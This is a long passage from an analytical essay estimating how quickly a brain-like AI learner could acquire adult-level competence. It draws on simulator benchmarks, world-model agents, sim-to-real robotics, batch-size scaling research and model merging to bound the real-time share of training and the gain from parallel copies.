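### Books and recordings

Text has no fixed speed. At 350 words a second, about 100 times a person's reading speed, a learner would get through the 200 million words of a human upbringing in just under a week. Recorded video is nearly as easy to speed up, because the whole file exists before the learner starts watching. At 100 times normal speed, 110,000 hours of video (a person's waking time to age 20) would take 46 days. There is plenty of video, since people upload that much to YouTube in about four hours.

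But a recording doesn't respond to the learner's actions. A learner watching a recording of a child building a tower of blocks can't find out what would have happened with a wider base. It needs a world it can act in to find that out.

### One simulated world or a hundred thousand

Robotics researchers do much of their training in physics simulators, programs that calculate how bodies move and collide. The advertised speeds are enormous, but they usually add up thousands of separate worlds running at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, tested several simulators on one gaming graphics card. In one test, each world contained a robot arm making random movements, and the researchers added worlds until the card could hold no more. Each step covered a hundredth of a second, so a world that completes 100 steps a second is running in real time. Dividing the total by the number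 of worlds gives the speed of each one:

| Simulator | Worlds at once | Total speed compared with real time | Speed of each world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 131,072 | 111,000 | 0.85 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 524,288 | 35,400 | 0.07 |
| Isaac Lab | 32,768 | 18,500 | 0.56 |

In one second of real time, Genesis simulated about 31 hours of arm movement in total, but less than a second for each arm. A learner that had to take its experience in order would have gained it faster from a real arm.

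The same pattern holds on bigger machines. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes Nvidia's simulator of that name, reports that eight data-centre GPUs reached over 1.6 million steps a second while training robot arms to open a drawer in 16,384 worlds, or at most about 100 steps a second in each world. Robots in such tasks typically choose an action 50 or 60 times a second, so each world ran at no more than about twice normal speed, although this figure includes the time spent on learning.

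A world that has a processor to itself can run much faster. In 2012, the developers of the simulator MuJoCo reported that a 12-core computer could calculate the motion of a simple humanoid about 400,000 times a second, or 33,000 times per core. If each calculation covers a hundredth of a second, one core could run one body at about 330 times normal speed. Serial experience depends on this single-body speed, which is well above the range of 10 to 100 times for the learner itself.

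However, a childhood takes more than simulating one body in an empty room. The learner also has to see, and drawing the images often takes more computing than the physics. If the learner needs 30 frames per subjective second, running at 100 times human speed requires 3,000 frames a second from a single viewpoint. A computer that draws a detailed scene 300 times a second would limit the learner to 10 times human speed. The computer can't draw the frames in advance because each one depends on what the learner does.

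Extra GPUs don't remove every bottleneck. In the drawer task, a workstation with one gaming GPU and a processor with very fast cores nearly matched a server with two professional GPUs. *Isaac Lab* attributes this to parts of the program that run on a single core, and its developers hope to remove those bottlenecks in later versions and in Newton, a newer physics engine. Developers who wanted to train one fast learner would have a stronger reason to remove them than today's robotics researchers, who can usually add more worlds instead.

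Accuracy is another problem. Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball down a wooden slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide. They did this 16 times in reality and 16 times in each simulator, then matched the final positions of the real and simulated cubes as closely as possible. The average distance between matched positions was 2.5 cm in the best simulator and 5.4 cm in Isaac Lab. In Madrona, the cubes hardly slowed down on the floor and ended up about two metres from where they should have been.

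Two sets of real trials would probably also differ by some of that distance, since tiny differences can change how a stack collapses. A learner that only needs to know that towers fall when hit could also manage with a large error. But this was a simple test, with hard objects and carefully measured friction, whereas a kitchen also has dough, steam and running water.

### Practising in imagination

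Instead of programming the physics themselves, developers can train a neural network on video until it can generate a world that responds to the player's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, produced 24 frames a second, which is normal speed, and kept its worlds consistent for a few minutes. A childhood would require consistency for much longer, since a child who leaves a toy under the bed expects it to be there next week.

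Short imagined episodes can still be useful. Waymo uses a simulator built on Genie 3 to practise driving situations. It generates the camera and laser sensor readings that Waymo's cars would get. But the most impressive results come from games.

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap published in 2025, learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without playing it during training. As Knoche describes the method, the researchers first trained a network to predict how the picture would change after each action, using 2,500 hours of recordings that showed the screen and the player's key presses and mouse movements. Using notes in the data about events such as finding an item, they then trained an agent inside the network's simulated version of the game, rewarding it for doing well there. They tested it in the real game only after this training.

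It beat earlier agents that had learned by imitating 100 times as much video. It also learned most of what it knew about the effects of actions even when the researchers removed the key presses and mouse movements from all but 100 hours of the recordings. This is encouraging for training a machine on ordinary video, which shows what people do but not the commands their brains send to their muscles.

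But Dreamer 4 found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts, and 2,500 hours is far more practice than a person needs to find one. The experiment is better evidence that a learner can do without live experience than that it can learn from a small amount of experience.

EfficientZero V2, another agent with a learned world model, does learn from little live experience. Before it acts, it picks a few actions, predicts what each would lead to, and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. It also goes back over old games with its improved model to look for better actions. After about two hours of play on each of a set of Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark. The mean was higher, at 2.43 times, because it did extremely well at a few games. It did badly at some games where rewards are rare and take long exploration to find.

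Byrnes's reasoning about AlphaZero's 40 million practice games implies that imagined play also counts as experience, so EfficientZero V2's experience includes more than its two hours of live Atari play.

But imagined practice can save a lot of calendar time. Suppose a skill takes 1,000 hours of practice and the learner can do 900 of them in imagination, at 100 times human speed. The live practice takes 100 hours and the imagined practice takes nine, so the total falls from 1,000 hours to 109. The learner gets the same amount of experience, but most of it has moved from r, the part that happens in real time, to Y.

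Imagination might save subjective time as well. Someone planning a journey thinks "take the train, then walk" without imagining every step. A commenter on Knoche's essay suggested that people might also run unconscious simulations orders of magnitude faster than real events. Byrnes replied that he didn't find this plausible, but didn't explain why. In any case, a learner can only usefully practise in imagination what its world model gets roughly right. If the model is wrong about ice, imagined skating will teach the learner the wrong habits, and it will need real ice to discover the mistake.

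### Talking to machines and to people

Most of what a child learns about other people comes from being with them. People speak about two and a half words a second, so a learner running at 100 times human speed would need nearly seven subjective minutes to hear a ten-word sentence.

A language model could keep up with a sped-up learner better than a person could. In 2025, Llama 4 Maverick generated 750 words a second for a single user, about 300 times as fast as a person speaks. Even a model that produced 50 tokens a second would be about 15 times as fast as a person. Language models could therefore serve as patient tutors and simulated classmates at close to the learner's own speed. Nobody knows how well that would prepare the learner for real people, who get bored, keep secrets and remember past arguments.

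The time a learner would need for live conversation depends on how much of the speech it hears must be live. Of the 200 million words a person takes in by adulthood, about 145 million are spoken. If the learner had to hear all of these live, one after another, at two and a half words a second, r would be about 16,000 hours, or 1.8 years without a break. But much of the speech around a child comes from other people's conversations, which a recording could replace. If only a tenth of the spoken words had to be live, hearing them would take 67 days.

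One fast learner could also talk to many people at once, much as a chess master plays thirty opponents by walking from board to board. With 100 people, it could have 1,600 hours of conversation in 16 hours. This would work for practising small talk or explaining a recipe, but the learner would still have to wait a month to find out whether a friend keeps a promise made for next month.

Earlier plans for raising machines mostly assumed human teachers. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. As a first approximation, he expected this to take as much work as teaching a human child. He didn't think the machine needed legs or eyes, because Helen Keller's education had shown that two-way communication with a teacher could be enough.

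In 2009, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj proposed an "AGI preschool", where a young AI would play with blocks and other toys under a teacher's supervision. The school could be a real room with a robot or a virtual one with animated characters. Toys are easier to supply in a virtual classroom, but as long as a person controls the teacher, lessons can't go faster than that person can teach.

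### Does knowledge have to wait for the world?

Byrnes expects a machine trained on books, videos and virtual worlds to need only a little physical practice at the end. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he points out that people used to the real world adapt quickly to virtual reality. A machine would have to go from virtual worlds to the real one, which could be harder because virtual worlds leave out most of the real world's complications and are made for people who already know it.

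Hawkins, whose theory inspired Monty, is a useful opponent because he also thinks engineers can build machines that learn as the cortex does. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he accepts that a silicon cortex might think almost a million times faster than a brain. But he says such machines “cannot acquire new knowledge a million times faster”, because learning usually requires physical contact with the world. A helicopter pilot has to practise to learn how small movements of the controls affect the aircraft. Someone who runs a chip factory needs years on the job to learn the subtle ways production can go wrong. He adds that astronomers had to build a new type of telescope and collect data for years before they could find planets around other stars.

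In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar argument about science. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without experiments. He says a superhuman AI couldn't work out how cells age by reading everything biologists have written. It would need new experiments, and these would be slow because cells have a slow metabolism. Researchers can simulate a cell faster than a real one lives, but they have to check the simulation against real cells at the real cells' speed.

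These are good arguments about discovery, but weaker ones about how long a machine would take to reach adult competence. Astronomers needed years to find the planets, but a student can read about them in an afternoon. Kelly's point about checking simulations also matters less here, because developers could test a virtual world before training began and reuse it for every later run.

Hawkins is also arguing against a million-fold speed-up, whereas the range for the learner is only 10 to 100 times normal speed. He concedes that practising in a simulator could be faster than in a real helicopter, but objects that it "would still take time". At 100 times normal speed, 1,000 hours of simulator practice would take ten hours. He makes larger exceptions for mathematics and for a machine that explores the internet by following links.

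The chip factory is his best example, because much of what its experts know has never been written down. But a typical adult couldn't run a chip factory either. A machine might learn everything a typical adult knows in a few weeks and then need years of work in the factory, as a person would.

Hawkins thinks a learner has to move and observe the result, but the movement can be virtual. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview about the book, he says that people learn the layout of a house by walking from room to room, and a new phone app by touching things to see what happens. He expects some AI systems to have no physical movements at all. So he and Byrnes could agree on training an AI in a virtual world and disagree mainly about how much that training would leave out.

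A stronger argument for a body comes from the Cog project, in which MIT researchers built a humanoid robot in the 1990s. According to *The role and nature of learning for an artifact*, they suspected a machine would understand language better if it perceived the physical world much as people do. For example, children first learn the idea of a path by moving towards things they want, and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people later use the same idea in more abstract thinking. A machine that has never moved around might therefore miss part of what "career path" means.

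Perhaps so, but people who have never walked still understand the phrase. A simulated body could also move along simulated paths, so the argument supports giving the learner some kind of body, but not necessarily a physical one.

### From the simulator to the robot

Robots provide a more direct test of whether virtual experience prepares a learner for reality. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues took about 20 minutes to train a four-legged robot to cross uneven ground, using thousands of simulated copies on one GPU, and the trained behaviour worked on the real robot. More recently, the Robotics and AI Institute used the Isaac Lab simulator to train Spot, a dog-like robot made by Boston Dynamics. With no further training in the real world, Spot ran at up to 5.2 metres a second, nearly three times its normal limit. Other researchers have used Isaac Lab to train multi-fingered robot hands to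 work directly from camera images.

One of the main techniques is to make every simulated world slightly different, varying friction, weights, colours and lighting so that the robot can't rely on any particular value. The real world will probably fall somewhere within that range, so a robot that copes with all of it should cope with the real world too. The Spot team also had to model the robot's motors in detail, including their delays and the limits on their force. They used evolutionary methods to reduce the remaining differences between the simulated robot and the real one.

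These results support Byrnes, because the final stage of learning in the real world took no time. They also cover the kind of learning that Hawkins thinks is hardest to speed up, where small changes in movement have small effects. But running and gripping depend mostly on forces that engineers can calculate, while looking after a toddler or calming an angry customer depends on how people behave, and nobody has a good simulator for that.

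Robotics companies are also collecting real experience on a large scale. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist reported training a model on 270,000 hours of real-world recordings of objects being handled, about two and a half times the hours a person is awake before age 20. It was adding 10,000 hours a week, which would take at least 60 machines recording around the clock. Self-driving cars have collected much more experience, but only of driving.

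So the total amount of real experience needn't be a bottleneck, even for a learner that needs years of it. But these hours come from many machines at once, so they can replace a single learner's practice only if that learner can learn from what the other machines did, and only where the next attempt doesn't depend on the result of the last.

Simulated practice can also spare a learner the problem of acting in a world that keeps moving while it thinks. In most research on Atari games, the game stops while the agent chooses its next move, so EfficientZero V2's two hours are hours of game time and don't include any extra time its computer spent planning. In 2025 John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game *Doom*, demonstrated a rig in which the game continues while the agent thinks. A camera films the screen of a real Atari console, motors move the joystick, and each decision takes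 effect after a delay.

An emulator can run the same games at about 100 times normal speed, so Carmack's rig doesn't save time. It tests whether an agent can learn from a game that doesn't pause while the agent thinks. A brain-like learner should find this easier than today's agents do, because the brain evolved in a world that doesn't pause either. If the learner runs faster than a brain, it will also have more time to think between frames.

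### The part that can't be rushed

If a fixed share of an upbringing has to happen in real time, it sets a floor on training time that no computer can lower. For a 20-year upbringing with the rest running at 100 times human speed, the totals for one learner look like this:

| Share that must happen in real time | Floor | Total training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 days | 80 days |
| 1% | 73 days | 145 days |
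| 10% | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 10.1 years |

In the 1% case, running everything else at 1,000 times human speed would reduce the total from 145 days to 80. Another tenfold increase would save less than a week. In the 10% case, the increase to 1,000 times would save only about two months out of more than two years. The minimum times would be shorter for a learner that didn't sleep. If it needed only the hours a person spends awake and could train around the clock, the 1% would take about 46 days.

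Nobody has measured the right percentage, but the hours in a human childhood give some idea of what r might be. If Byrnes is right, the learner might need about eight days to adjust to the real world, the equivalent of roughly ten 20-hour courses of driving lessons. A more cautious developer might allow about four months, with 67 days for live conversation and 54 days for physical practice, which is how long infants' 1,300 hours of walking practice would take without a break.

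So a plausible range for r is about one week to four months for the competence of a typical adult. It could be much longer if the learner had to live through the slow consequences of its decisions, such as a quarrel that takes a year to mend. For programming or mathematics alone, it could be close to zero, because nearly everything the learner had to practise would already be on a computer. Even there, some lessons would take time. Hawkins notes that his team's brain simulations run for days, and someone learning to do that kind of research has to wait for the results.

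## Could many copies learn at once and pool what they learn?

Waiting for results slows learning less if a hundred copies of the learner can each wait for a different result and then share what they found. The copies could also divide up reading, practice and conversation. The gain from parallel copies, p, measures how much time this saves. It depends on whether developers can combine what the copies have learned into a single learner.

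In the comments on *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes posed this as a thought experiment in which a model resembling an eight-year-old's brain is copied ten times. For the next hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a TV programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. He asked whether everything the ten copies learned could then be put into one model, and whether that model would be at least as good as one that had done the ten activities in turn.

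Byrnes thinks a machine-learning engineer would say copies can obviously pool what they learn, because the field has always worked this way. He counts that as some evidence, but he assumes the brain's algorithm is very different from the ones engineers use. He imagines a biologist saying there is every reason to think brains can't merge, since they didn't evolve to. Byrnes himself thinks some lessons still have to come in order, but he is cautiously optimistic that copies could fit 30 subjective years of experience into fewer than 30 if they study very different things and merge and split again often enough. He doesn't know whether that means 15 years, 5 or 2, which would make p 2, 6 or 15. His 140-day estimate assumed no gain from copies.

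A commenter replied that the biologist's answer assumes what it sets out to prove. Animals can't split or merge, and they can't store their experience for exact replay, so they would never have pooled it even if their learning algorithm allowed it. That seems right, but it only removes an argument against merging. Evolution also had no reason to keep brains mergeable, so we can't assume that they are.

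### Averaging the adjustments

Suppose a thousand processors hold identical copies of a neural network. Each processor works through different examples and calculates how to change every parameter to do better on them. The processors then average their proposed changes and apply the average to every copy, so the copies remain identical. The batch size is the total number of examples used in one such step.

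McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain why this works and when it stops helping. A single example is a noisy guide to how the network should change. Say the ideal change to some parameter is 1, and one example's suggestion is typically off by 10. Averaging 100 examples divides the error by the square root of 100, which brings it down to 1, as big as the ideal change itself. With 10,000 examples the error is only 0.1. The less noise there is, the bigger the step the network can safely take, up to a limit:

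progress per step = greatest possible progress / (1 + N/B)

B is the batch size, and N is the noise scale, which is roughly the variance of the suggestions divided by the square of the ideal change. Here N is 10² / 1² = 100. One example gives about 1% of the greatest possible progress per step, 100 examples give 50%, and 10,000 give 99%. Going from one example to 100 makes each step about 50 times as useful, but going from 100 to 10,000 makes it less than twice as useful.

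Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between sequential steps and data:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps the network takes to reach a given level of skill, and E is the number of examples it uses. S_min is the fewest steps it could take with unlimited data, and E_min is the fewest examples it could use with unlimited steps. To come within 10% of the fewest steps, we set S/S_min to 1.1. The first bracket is then 0.1, so the second must be 10, which makes E 11 times E_min.

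Researchers call E_min/S_min the critical batch size. The equation gives these costs for batches of different sizes:

| Batch size, compared with the critical size | Steps, compared with the fewest | Examples, compared with the fewest |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 101 | 1.01 |
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times | 1.01 | 101 |

It follows that S = S_min × (1 + critical batch size / B). A network that learns from one example at a time (B = 1) therefore takes (1 + critical batch size) times the minimum number of steps, and no amount of extra hardware can reduce the number of steps by more than this factor.

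The critical batch size varies enormously between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues measured about 20 for a network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers, about 15,000 for one that classified photographs, and over 10 million for agents that played the team video game Dota 2. They expected the value to be higher for harder tasks, because the examples have less in common, and for tasks with delayed rewards, because the delay adds noise. The commenter who replied to Byrnes concluded that a general AI could use about as much parallel hardware as its developers could buy, because it would train on a huge variety of difficult tasks.

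The derivation rests on assumptions that the researchers call unfounded, but the equation fits most of their training runs very well. It works less well for very small batches. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) points out that the equation implies training needs the least data with a batch of one, whereas in practice language models do best with larger batches, and the best size grows with the amount of data. So the comparison with one example at a time is only rough.

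### How large can a useful batch be?

Newer measurements on language models mostly favor parallel training. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data. On the same amount of data, a model ten times as big could use batches only about 20% larger. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, also found that model size had hardly any effect. Both teams found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data. Training on a hundred times as much data therefore allows batches ten times as large and takes only ten times as many steps.

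For a model with 302 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula B = 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of tokens of training data and B is the largest batch, in tokens, that wastes no more than 20% of the data. A person's 200 million words are about 270 million tokens, so the formula gives a batch of about 210,000 tokens, or roughly five days of waking life at 2,000 words an hour. With batches of that size, a network could get through a childhood's worth of language in about 1,500 steps, while a brain that adjusted itself once a second would take 400 million.

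This calculation extends the formula to less data than the researchers tested, and the resulting model would be poor, because today's networks learn much less than people do from the same words. But it shows how few sequential steps ordinary deep learning needs when the data is already available.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the largest batch size that does no harm changes during training. They took saved versions of two language models, OLMo 1B and 7B, and trained each for another two billion tokens with different batch sizes. The limit was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens, which is more language than a person takes in during an average year of growing up. The noise scale, calculated in the usual simplified way, underestimated this limit by several orders of magnitude.

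A model that started with small batches and doubled the batch size twice during training did slightly better than the original, with 43% fewer steps. If a brain-like learner followed the same pattern, its infancy would be harder to share among copies than its later education.

Some of the inefficiency of big batches comes from the training method. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a method called Muon keeps working at much larger batch sizes than AdamW, the usual choice. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, compared five methods and found that the best one for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens came third at 2 million.

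Dang and colleagues also increased the batch size sixteenfold partway through training, which temporarily made the model worse. A network can change in as many directions as it has parameters, and in a few of them a slightly oversized step does a lot of damage. When the researchers kept the small-batch updates in 0.001% of the directions, they avoided up to 59.5% of the harm. Engineers may therefore be able to raise the limits on parallel training, though nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm would also have a few directions this sensitive.

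### Thousands of years of practice

Game-playing systems show how far developers can push parallel experience. DeepMind reported that each AlphaStar agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft II during its 14 days of training, about 5,000 times as much as one player could fit into that time. (Cotra's figure of 10,000 lifetimes is much bigger, presumably because it counts the data processed and not years on the game's clock.)

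OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself in ten months and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI ran each game at only about half normal speed, because it could then fit slightly more than twice as many games onto the same machines. At that speed, one copy playing without a break for the whole ten months would have had about five months of experience, so almost everything the system learned came from pooling the experience of many copies.

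But p may have been well below 100,000, because a single copy that learned carefully from every game might have needed much less than 45,000 years. Large batches use extra data. In OpenAI's tests, bigger batches sped up early training, but by less than the increase in batch size. Both systems could also play as many games as their training required, whereas the developers of a brain-like learner might have to rely on slower or scarcer experience.

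The same trade appears in image recognition. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) compares ordinary small-batch training with training in which each step uses all 50,000 pictures in the dataset. Small-batch training took 117,000 steps and reached 90.1% accuracy with well-chosen settings and 84.3% with standard ones. Full-batch training took 3,000 steps and reached 89.2%.

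With unlimited hardware, full-batch training could therefore finish 39 times sooner. But the small batches held 128 pictures each, so the full-batch network went through about ten times as many pictures in total. It also needed some changes to the training method. On a dataset ten times as big, small batches reached 95.2% accuracy, while full-batch training reached 88.4% without those changes and 95.1% with them.

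### Some discoveries have to come in rounds

Copies can't plan around a discovery that none of them has made yet. For example, suppose a corridor has 60 locked doors, each with ten buttons. The right button opens the door, and a wrong one sends the learner back to the start. A single learner that remembered the result of every button it tried would make about 270 mistakes on average before getting through.

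Now suppose a million copies go in, and they share what they know only after all of them have finished a round. If each copy tries a different sequence for the first six doors, exactly one gets through all six. In the next round every copy knows those six buttons, and one of them gets past door 12. The copies need ten rounds to open all 60 doors, so together they are only about 27 times as fast as one copy. A billion copies could open nine doors a round but would still need seven rounds.

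In 2022 Jiawei Huang and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind, in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a task that lasts H steps. The learner can describe each situation and action with d known features, and both the rewards and the chances of what happens next are linear functions of those features. In each round the learner fixes a way of behaving, which may include random choices, and tries it N times from start to finish. It can change its behaviour only between rounds. In the worst case, the number of rounds it needs to find a nearly optimal way of behaving is at least proportional to

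H / log_d(N × H)

The number of copies, N, appears only inside the logarithm, so squaring N at most halves this minimum. Eliminating the rounds would take a number of copies that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

But this limit applies to the hardest tasks, and childhood learning differs from opening a corridor of locked doors in two ways. A wrong answer in mathematics often contains a clue to the right one, and someone who can read the combination in a book needs no rounds of guessing. Most of what an adult knows is already written down or on video. The theorem matters more for skills that a learner has to discover by trying, and for research that goes beyond what people know.

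It also assumes that copies don't learn during a round. Brain-like copies would, so a copy that reached the seventh door could work out the rest by itself. The developers could then wait longer between rounds, but the copies would have more time to diverge.

### Merging copies that have grown apart

After an hour spent on different activities, such as trucks, baking and sandcastles, Byrnes's ten copies are no longer identical. Averaging their parameters is then much riskier than averaging a single step, because each copy has made many adjustments that depend on its own earlier ones.

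Training copies separately for short periods seems to do little harm. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which eight copies of a language model each take about 500 training steps alone before pooling their changes. The result was as good as a model whose copies had synchronised at every step, even though each copy trained on a different kind of text. The next year the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers on three continents.

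Longer separations are harder to undo. In a test that is close to Byrnes's thought experiment, Prateek Yadav and colleagues (2023) took a trained image model, made eight copies and trained each on a different task, such as recognising cars, traffic signs or types of land in satellite pictures. They then tried to merge the eight specialists into one model. These are the average accuracies on the eight tasks:

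| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate specialists | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| One model that learned all eight tasks together | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| A plain average of the specialists | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| The researchers' improved merging method | 73.6% | 86.0% |

So one model could learn all eight tasks almost perfectly, but merging didn't produce such a model. If one copy in eight learns about traffic signs and the others don't change the relevant parameters, averaging keeps only an eighth of the change. Adding the changes would keep all of it, but then anything that all eight copies learned would count eight times. Yadav's team dropped small changes and, where copies had changed a parameter in opposite directions, kept only the changes in the prevailing direction. That recovered some of the loss, and the larger model lost less to begin with. A network as big as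 a brain might do better still, but nobody has tested one.

The copies also need enough shared training before they split. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of each of several image-recognition networks on the same pictures in different orders. When they made the copies at the start of training, averaging the two copies' weights produced a network far worse than either. When they waited until a small network had finished about 3% of its training, or a larger one about 20%, the average performed almost as well as the copies. An eight-year-old is therefore a better starting point than a newborn, for much the same reason that language models can use bigger batches later in training.

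### Sharing recordings

Developers could pool the copies' experience instead of merging their parameters. Each copy would record its hour of experience, and one central learner would then go through all the recordings. The commenter who replied to Byrnes gives the example of a maze full of traps, where anyone would rather watch other people go through first. But if the central learner has to watch ten one-hour recordings at normal speed, it avoids the danger without saving any time.

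Replay can be faster than life, though. If k copies each live for an hour and the central learner replays all k hours at f times normal speed, a round takes 1 + k/f hours. The gain is

p = k / (1 + k/f)

If f is 20, as in the fastest replay in rats' brains, ten copies give a p of 6.7, a hundred copies give 16.7, and no number of copies can give more than 20. This assumes that watching a recording teaches as much as living through the events, which is doubtful for physical skills. But the central learner could skip whatever it already knew, which would be most of a typical hour.

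The copies could also tell one another what they had learned, as people do. Byrnes doubts this would help much before the AI reached human level, because the AI could already learn from human textbooks and lectures.

### Would the brain's learning rule allow it?

Nobody knows what rule the brain uses to adjust its connections, so we can only list some ways in which merging could go well or badly. Merging would be easier if each experience changed only a few connections. Suppose an hour's learning changes a random 1% of them in each copy. With ten copies, about 9% of the connections changed in one copy would also change in at least one other, so developers could add most of the changes together without a clash. With a hundred copies, the overlap would be about 63%. Real changes also wouldn't be random, since learning about baking and learning about sandcastles probably both involve connections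 that deal with hands, shapes and wet materials.

Copies' changes are harder to average when the learning rule adjusts them after every moment than when it waits for a batch, because each adjustment builds on the one before. If merging keeps only a tenth of what a copy learned from the start of the truck book, what it learned from the end may no longer fit with what remains. Brains also grow and remove connections, so two copies might build different structures for the same job. Frequent merging would reduce these problems, but researchers would have to find out how often the copies need to merge.

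Another commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the brain seems to learn quickly from one moment at a time, without averaging out noise over many examples as artificial networks do. If so, it may gain less from copies. The critical batch size is defined as the fewest examples a learner needs divided by the fewest steps it needs. A learner that needs a thousand times fewer examples, but just as many steps, therefore has a critical batch size a thousand times smaller. Good sample efficiency could thus make both Y and p smaller.

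Byrnes's imagined biologist similarly worries that the brain's parts are so interdependent that a big change to how it operates would make everything else fail. Byrnes disagrees, and says the first commenter does too. He expects the algorithm to follow a few principles that people can understand, in which case engineers could change it to make merging easier. For instance, each copy could store its day's experience separately and adjust its main network only when all the copies synchronise. The copies would then learn more in batches than moment by moment, though each might learn less during the day.

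### A range for p

A sensible range for p is 1 to 10. The low end is Byrnes's original assumption that the copies can't pool what they learn. The high end is a judgement based on three rough figures: ten copies with fast replay would give a gain of about 7, the invented syllabus with its chain of prerequisites gave 3.3, and Byrnes's guesses run from 2 to 15. If a brain-like algorithm could learn in large batches as well as today's networks do, p might reach the thousands, but then prerequisites would probably become the bottleneck.

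Copies could shorten r as well, by dividing up the live conversation and physical practice, if they could merge what they learned from it.

Once a single learner has grown up, developers can copy it without merging anything. Sending a 100-terabyte mind over a 100-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, and sending a 10-gigabyte mind over the same connection takes about a second. The copies could then specialise permanently, one in trucks, one in baking and one in sandcastles, since a company that needed all three skills could employ all three copies.

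## Could parts that are already trained replace the early years?

Developers who can copy a grown learner can also use the copy as the starting point for the next one, so they only have to pay for a childhood once. Even the first brain-like learner might skip part of its childhood by borrowing from today's AI. There are four possible shortcuts:

| Shortcut | What passes across | What may not |
|---|---|---|
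| Start from a saved copy of an earlier brain-like learner | Everything that learner knew, including its faults | The freedom to change the design |
| Build in a trained vision system, language model or world model | Whatever the part can recognise or predict | The ability to correct the part from new experience |
| Use a trained model as a teacher or companion | Whatever the model can explain or act out | Physical skills, and anything the model gets wrong |
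| Wire in structure by hand | Whatever programmers know how to write down | Most of what a child knows |

A child has been awake for about 25,000 hours by the age of six, less than a quarter of the 110,000 waking hours before age 20. A learner running at 50 times human speed would get through those 25,000 hours in three weeks, so replacing them would save three weeks out of about 13 for the whole upbringing. If the learner ran no faster than a person, replacing them would save nearly three years. A shortcut would also save more time if it covered what children learn at school.

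### Starting from a saved learner

Saved copies reduce the time lost to mistakes. Suppose a run of 12 subjective years takes 14 months, and at the end the developers find a fault that arose just after the ninth year. If they saved a copy at the end of that year, they only have to repeat three subjective years, which takes less than four months. The repair adds a quarter of a run to n instead of a whole one. But if the fault dates from the first year, as damage during a critical period might, a saved copy saves little time.

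Developers will also want to change the design between runs, and then the old copy may not fit. OpenAI changed the network or the game about twenty times during the ten months it spent training OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system. Each time, it carried the trained parameters over to the new version and set any new connections so that the network played as before. OpenAI estimated that starting again after every change would have taken 40 months. It then trained a new network from scratch with the final design. After two months, and with a fifth of the computation, the new network was winning 98% of its games against the original.

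Part of the reason must be that the fresh network never had to unlearn habits from older versions of the game. But starting from trained parameters, or "warm-starting", can worsen performance even when the task hasn't changed. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared an image classifier trained on a random half of a set of photographs and then on the whole set with a fresh one trained on the whole set from the start. Both learned the training pictures equally well, but on new pictures the fresh network got 78.0% right and the warm-started one 74.4%. With 100 categories instead of ten, the scores were 41.4% and 35.0%. On pictures of house numbers, which are easier to classify, there was almost no difference.

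Just a few passes through the first half of the pictures were enough to harm the network's later performance. When the pictures arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap between the warm-started network and a fresh one widened as training went on. Some settings let the warm-started network catch up, but it then took as long to train as a fresh one, apparently because it had forgotten the first half.

A trained network's predictions for the old pictures are already confident, so those pictures hardly change its parameters, while the new ones change them a lot. Ash and Adams remedied this by multiplying every parameter by a number such as 0.6 and adding a little random noise before training on the new pictures. This mostly preserves the network's top predictions but makes them less confident, so old and new pictures influence training more equally. The resulting network was as accurate as one trained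 from scratch and trained much faster.

They also tried moving a network from one set of pictures to another. The head start often helped when new pictures were scarce and often hurt when they were plentiful. If the same is true of a brain-like learner, trained parts would be most useful for skills in which practice is scarce, such as handling real objects, and less useful for reading, because developers can supply almost unlimited text. But these were small image classifiers, and nobody knows whether a brain-like learning algorithm would have the same weakness or whether the same fix would work.

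### Transplanting and teaching

Borrowing a part from a different kind of AI is harder, because a trained network's knowledge is spread over millions or billions of numbers that only work together. Two networks of the same design can do a job equally well while using different units for the same part of it, so copying a connection from one to the other doesn't transfer any knowledge. A brain-like learner might also use different kinds of numbers. For example, it might represent a cup by which small group of cells is active, and record how reliable each connection has been, which a language model doesn't do.

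The learner would also need to revise the trained part. Backpropagation can correct a language model because it traces each error back through every layer. A learning rule that only compares the activity of neighbouring cells may be unable to do that, so a language model inside a brain-like learner could keep its original mistakes.

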